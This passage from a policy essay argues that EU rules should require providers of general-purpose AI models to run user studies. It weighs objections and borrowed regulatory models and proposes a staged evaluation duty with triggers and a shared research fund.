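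Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people from commercial and non-profit developers. One said that companies avoid reporting on the environment because they don't want to look bad, and another said that the political climate had led them to play down bias. The interviewees were few and mostly from Europe and North America, but their accounts fit the scores.

The seven topics cover what a developer can measure without studying users, and Reuel and colleagues deliberately left out effects on people and society. So the study can't show how often companies run trials with people. Some do so voluntarily, as OpenAI did by taking part in the four-week chatbot trial. Still, a company that has stopped reporting its electricity use, which is easy to measure, seems unlikely to volunteer for a slow and expensive study that might embarrass it. The searches ended in October 2025, before the Commission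 could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, so the scores can't show whether enforcement has changed anything.

### What a duty would add

The most direct argument for a legal duty is that some evidence won't exist without one. A developer told Reuel and colleagues that evaluations are often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." A company that studies whether its chatbot makes people dependent pays for the research and may have to publish unfavorable findings about its own product. Its competitors, whose chatbots probably have similar effects, get the findings for free, so each company is better off waiting for another to do the research.

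Outsiders can fill part of the gap and have produced most of the detailed work on bias, but they depend on companies for staged rollouts and usage records. Only 8% of developers' reports mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators, and outsiders had hardly covered the subject because the companies hold the information.

A duty could also make results comparable. In the 2026 persuasion experiments, most of the effect had faded months later. Two providers with equally persuasive models could therefore publish different but accurate figures, if one reported the immediate effect and the other the lasting one. If a regulator fixed the outcome, the comparison group and the date of the follow-up, people could tell which model is more persuasive.

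Finally, the public has little reason to trust research that a company may abandon without telling anyone. If a provider runs three small studies of loneliness and publishes only the most flattering one, readers can't know about the other two. A legal duty could require providers to register each study before it starts, as Hong and colleagues did with the biology trial, and to publish a summary whatever the result.

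Experts broadly favour compulsory assessment, though the best survey of them covers user studies only indirectly. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) asked 76 specialists to rate 27 safety measures against four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, and bias and discrimination. Depending on the risk, 70% to 86% agreed that pre-release risk assessments would effectively reduce it, and 62% to 87% said the same of third-party audits.

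These are opinions about what would work, and nobody has measured whether it does. Only six people in the sample (7.9%) came from industry. The questions also assumed that the law would require each measure, that companies would carry it out well and that competent regulators would oversee it, all of which critics of regulation doubt. The survey described a risk assessment as covering foreseeable misuse and tests for dangerous capabilities, so an expert could agree with that and still think trials with users are a waste of money.

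### Objections and replies

#### The methods are immature

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues want much more of this research, but they accept that AI evaluation isn't yet a mature science. A science needs both instruments that give consistent results and findings that hold outside the test, and evaluators often have neither. If the law required immature tests, companies would spend money on numbers that mean little.

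Weidinger and colleagues reply that measurement in other fields improved through use. Early thermometers disagreed with one another, and engineers used the disagreements to build better ones. Work on car safety first focused on drivers' mistakes, then on whether the car protected its occupants in a crash, and later, in Europe, on pedestrians and cyclists as well. Waiting for a finished definition of a safe car would have delayed regulation by decades.

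A bad measure can also become permanent. Researchers built two benchmarks, Winogender and Winobias, to test how well a program works out whom a pronoun refers to. Rauh and colleagues report that, because the tests record links between gender and occupation, developers began to use them as general measures of social bias, and researchers then copied the approach for image models. Of the 95 evaluations of representation and toxicity in the review, 23% measured bias through links between binary gender and occupation. This habit formed without any legal requirement, and a law that named a particular test would make such a habit even harder to break.

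A legal duty should specify the question a provider has to answer and the quality of evidence required, but leave the choice of test open. It should also cover only what existing methods can measure. Randomised experiments can already measure changes of opinion or differences between two versions of a chatbot. A single provider has no comparable way to measure its model's effect on employment, so a duty to do so would produce guesswork.

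#### A general-purpose model has no single use to test

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why older rules on testing don't transfer well to general-purpose models. A system that scores loan applicants has one task, so an evaluator knows what to measure and what kind of data the system will receive, and can compare its predictions with what borrowers later did. A second evaluator can repeat the test. A general-purpose model might write anything from children's stories to legal documents, so rules for the model itself tend to rely on technical features such as the amount of computing used in training, which are weak indicators of any particular harm. Wang and colleagues recommend that regulation target uses and impacts instead.

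This is a serious objection to requiring providers to test models with users, because a trial always tests some particular use. But it applies even more strongly to relying on general benchmarks, and the remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is close to sociotechnical evaluation. Providers with their own popular chatbots also know a good deal about how people use them, so they could study the most common uses and any that are rare but dangerous. Some harms, such as persuasion and flattery, occur in so many uses that a result from one use is at least a useful warning about the others.

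The objection is stronger for a provider that sells model access only to other companies, because any study would need a downstream provider's help.

#### Studies take longer than release cycles

The biology and chatbot trials took weeks, not counting planning and analysis. A provider that releases a model every two months would often be studying a version it was about to replace. If every release had to wait for a trial, the law would in effect limit how often providers could release models. That might be a good idea, but it needs a better justification than the time a questionnaire study takes.

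A study can remain useful after the model it tested is withdrawn. The persuasion experiments suggest that AI's advantage comes from how much information it can deliver, and that will probably remain true of the next model. A provider can use such findings to decide which changes to a model need a new study. The legal duty has to include a rule for making that decision, because a provider in a hurry will tend to classify its latest change as minor.

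#### Small providers would suffer most

Reuel and colleagues warn that new reporting requirements could burden small developers and organisations in the Global South most. The cost of participants' time in two trials gives a rough idea of how large the burden might be. In the chatbot trial, 981 people were asked to take part for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, or about 2,300 hours in total. At an assumed €15 an hour, their time would cost roughly €34,000. The 153 people in the biology trial could have spent up to 24,000 hours in the laboratory, which would cost about €360,000 at the same rate, before equipment. Staff and ethical review would add a lot to both totals.

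Automated tests also cost money. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues report that a single run of HELM, a large collection of benchmarks from Stanford, on 30 models in 2022 required $38,000 in fees for the commercial models and 20,000 hours of computing on specialised chips for the open ones.

The EU's systemic risk rules apply only to providers that have spent tens of millions of euros on training a model, and these companies can afford a questionnaire study. A start-up that builds a homework tutor on somebody else's model can't easily afford one. The duty should therefore depend on the training threshold and the number of users, and small companies should only have to pass on complaints and incidents. Providers with similar products could also share the cost of one study that tests all of those products, which would make the results easier to compare.

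#### Requirements invite box-ticking

Companies might run the cheapest study that satisfies the rule. Reuel and colleagues see this risk in their own scores, which measure how much detail a report contains, not the quality of the evaluation, so a thorough description of a poor test would get the top score.

User studies carry a particular temptation, because a small study is less likely to find a harm. Suppose a provider compares a new chatbot with an old one, and 5% of the users of each become dependent. If each group has n people, the largest increase that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is about:

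1.96 × √(2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / n)

With 100 people in each group, this comes to 6 percentage points. The provider could truthfully report finding no difference even if the new chatbot had raised dependence from 5% to 11%. With 1,000 people in each group, the limit falls to 1.9 points.

A regulator can remove the temptation by requiring the provider to rule out an increase above some limit, such as three points, rather than asking whether the study found an increase. The study with 100 people would then fail and the one with 1,000 would pass, so providers would have a reason to recruit more people. Drug regulators use this kind of test when a new treatment has to be no worse than an existing one. Somebody still has to set the limit, and the provider shouldn't do it alone, because it is a judgement about acceptable harm.

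### Models to borrow from

#### Staged clinical trials

A new drug goes through laboratory tests, then small trials for serious side effects, and then larger trials that compare it with an existing treatment or a placebo. Each stage exposes more people, but only after the earlier results justify it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues put equal weight on what happens after approval, since drug companies can't foresee every side effect or every use that doctors will find. Reports to an American database of vaccine side effects helped reveal that COVID-19 vaccines could cause myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. The authorities then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for males aged 12 to 17, the group most affected. Reports of medical devices that failed patients of some races also led to new guidelines on who should take part in trials before a device goes on sale.

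Drugs and AI models differ in ways that limit the comparison. A drug keeps the same formula for decades and treats named conditions, while a provider may change a model several times a year and can't list what people will do with it. A drug company also needs a regulator's approval before it can sell a drug, whereas a provider that has signed the Code can release its model once it has sent the AI Office a report. AI regulation could still adopt the order of the stages and the duty to report harm without making providers wait years to release a model.

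#### HUDERIA

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted it on 28 November 2024. (OECD's *HUDERIA* (2026) dates the adoption to 2025, but the Council's own text gives the earlier date.) The method builds on a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute in Britain. Public bodies and companies can use it throughout a system's life.

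Under HUDERIA, the assessor plans how to reduce the risks it has identified. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* gives the example of a hiring system found to be biased against some groups, where the plan might be to change the algorithm or add human oversight. The assessor must then repeat the assessment regularly as the technology and its surroundings change. The Council opened a training academy and an online platform for the method in June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe launched HUDERIA methodology for risk and impact assessment*, and the OECD says an accompanying model followed in 2026.

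HUDERIA is useful here mainly because it emphasizes reassessment and starts with people's rights instead of the model's abilities. It is guidance with no legal force, so it can't show how companies would behave under a legal duty. It also suits a hiring system much better than a general-purpose model, since the assessor has to know who will use the system and on whom.

#### Voluntary national testing

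The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) reports that by September 2024 the American and British governments had persuaded the major AI companies to let new national safety institutes evaluate their models. France, Canada, Japan and Singapore had institutes with similar tasks. Such institutes can do excellent research with human participants. Researchers from the British institute took part in the persuasion experiments, which are among the largest human interaction evaluations so far.

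Public bodies can study a released chatbot in this way without special powers, because they can use it like everyone else. They need the company's cooperation to test unreleased versions, see usage records or randomise a rollout, and a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Voluntary testing is therefore a good way to develop methods, but it is least dependable for the information that only providers have.

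### What the AI Office has commissioned

The AI Office is already paying for work on sociotechnical risk. The European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, a notice for a 2025 tender, divides outside work on assessing general-purpose models into six lots. Four cover the risks that the Code specifies, a fifth covers "sociotechnical risks", and the last is for software to test AI agents. For the five risk lots, contractors are to hold workshops, describe how harm could occur, propose thresholds and build tests that only the Commission can see. They may also have to carry out complex evaluations on request, such as red teaming and uplift studies. The whole tender was worth €9.08 million, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *AI Office Tender*, or about €1.5 million per lot if split equally.

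Technopolis Group, the consultancy that won the sociotechnical work, had earlier helped the AI Office prepare the Code. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) says the project began in January 2026 and will run to the end of 2028, with partners that include the Dutch research organisation TNO, the non-profit Algorithm Audit, and academics from Leiden and Oxford. They will develop risk models, evaluations and a toolkit for checking compliance, and report regularly on new risks. Other groups hold the remaining contracts. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* describes the non-profit FAR.AI's work on CBRN and its red teaming for the contract on manipulation.

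In this tender, "sociotechnical" names a group of risks, not a method. The contractors could therefore assess discrimination using only benchmarks, and could use an uplift study to assess biological risk, which falls under a different lot. The project places no new duty on providers, but it should leave the AI Office with people who know how to commission a user study and can recognise a bad one, which would be useful if such a duty were introduced. The budget would pay for a few such studies, but not for one on every important model.

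### A duty in three stages

A workable duty would match the effort to the size of the change. Before every release, the provider would carry out a screening that takes days. Certain events would then trigger a study with users. After release, the provider would monitor use and share what it finds.

The screening would use benchmarks, red teaming and scripted conversations to compare the new version with earlier ones. It would also record product changes, such as a new voice or a longer memory, because these can affect people even when the model stays the same. Simulated users could help at this stage but couldn't replace the user studies. Weidinger and colleagues hold that evaluating human interaction always requires human participants, and later comparisons of simulated and real customers support this view.

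Five events would trigger a user study:

- The provider releases a new generation of model.
- The product gains a feature that could change how people relate to it, or reaches a new audience such as children.
- A screening score has risen by more than a set amount since the last version that people tested.
- Incident reports or usage records suggest that the product is harming people.
- A year has passed since the last study.

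Whether the study has to finish before release would depend on the harm. If a model might help a novice to make a pathogen, the provider can't undo the damage, so the study has to come first, perhaps on a version from late in training. Emotional dependence builds slowly, so a provider can study it while only a small share of users have the new model. Weidinger and colleagues list staged releases and pilot studies among the methods for evaluating effects on society. People who fill in questionnaires about their mental health should know they are in a study and agree to it, even if companies routinely test new features on users without asking.

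#### A model updated every two months

A hypothetical year illustrates how the triggers would work. The provider's screening scores each version of the model for flattery, and a rise of more than 10% triggers a study. The January model scores 100.

| Release | Change | Flattery score | User study? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | New generation of model | 100 | Yes, because the model is new |
| March | Small update | 104 | No |
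| May | Small update | 108 | No |
| July | Small update | 112 | Yes, because the score is 12% above January's |
| September | Small update | 117 | No, because the score is only 4% above July's |
| November | Small update and an expressive voice | 122 | Yes, because of the voice |

The provider runs six screenings and three user studies. This result depends on comparing each version with the last one that people tested. If the provider compared each version only with the one before, each rise in the score would be under 5%, and the 10% rule would never apply. By November the chatbot would flatter people 22% more than in January, and nobody would have checked how that affected them.

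Timing remains a problem. With a protocol that an ethics committee has already approved, the January study might take two weeks to set up, four to run and two to analyse, so the results would arrive just as the March version came out. They would still be useful, because a version with slightly more flattery is unlikely to be much safer, and the provider would have to fix the problem in March or explain why the finding no longer applied. But people would have used the January version for two months by then. Releasing it to 1% of users at first would limit the damage. For a chatbot with 800 million users, that is still eight million people, far more than any of these studies needs.

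The scheme depends on the quality of its screening scores. The four-week trial suggests that changes in a score for flattery or warmth might be a poor guide to dependence. The yearly study is meant to reveal when this happens. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues recommend using evidence from real use to correct the early tests. Their example is AI-written code that runs properly but that people often misunderstand and misapply, which would be a reason to test how readable the code is as well as whether it works.

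Effects on society, such as the gap in young people's employment, don't fit a two-month cycle, and no study of a single version could measure them. For these effects, the provider's duty should be to supply data, and somebody else should do the research.

#### Who would design, pay for, run and review each stage

Weidinger and Isaac suggest that whoever is best placed to carry out each kind of evaluation should be responsible for it. Model developers are best placed to test capabilities, the companies that build applications and designated public authorities to assess effects on users, and wider public bodies to study effects on society. The table applies this division to the staged duty, with some changes to deal with conflicts of interest.

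| Stage | Who designs it | Who pays | Who runs it | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening | The AI Office sets common tests and the provider adds its own | Provider | Provider | External evaluators repeat a sample |
| User studies | Independent researchers, with advice from the provider and from people at risk | Large providers, through a shared fund | Universities or testing companies | An ethics committee beforehand, the AI Office and its scientific panel afterwards |
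| Monitoring of products | The AI Office specifies the records | Provider and large downstream providers | The same companies | Independent researchers with secure access |
| Research on society | Public research bodies | Public money and the shared fund | Public research bodies and statistical offices | Other researchers, after publication |

The shared fund is the most important change, because researchers would no longer depend on the provider they were studying for their next contract. Providers would pay according to their number of users, and the AI Office or a research council would choose who did the work. The provider would still have to supply the model and help with the rollout. It should be able to point out factual mistakes before publication, but not block publication. Results that could help someone build a weapon would need the kind of security review that Hong and colleagues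 arranged.

A provider without a consumer product would need a partner, most naturally the downstream provider with the most users. That partner could recruit participants, and the fund would cover the cost. Both companies would then learn whether a problem came from the model or the product, which neither could easily find out alone.

Some of this could begin under existing law. Signatories to the Code are expected to use state-of-the-art methods, so the AI Office could publish guidance on when it considers a study with people to be the state of the art. It could start with manipulation, a risk that every signatory already has to assess and for which the experiments are well developed. A compulsory fund and a general right for researchers to use companies' records would almost certainly need new legislation.
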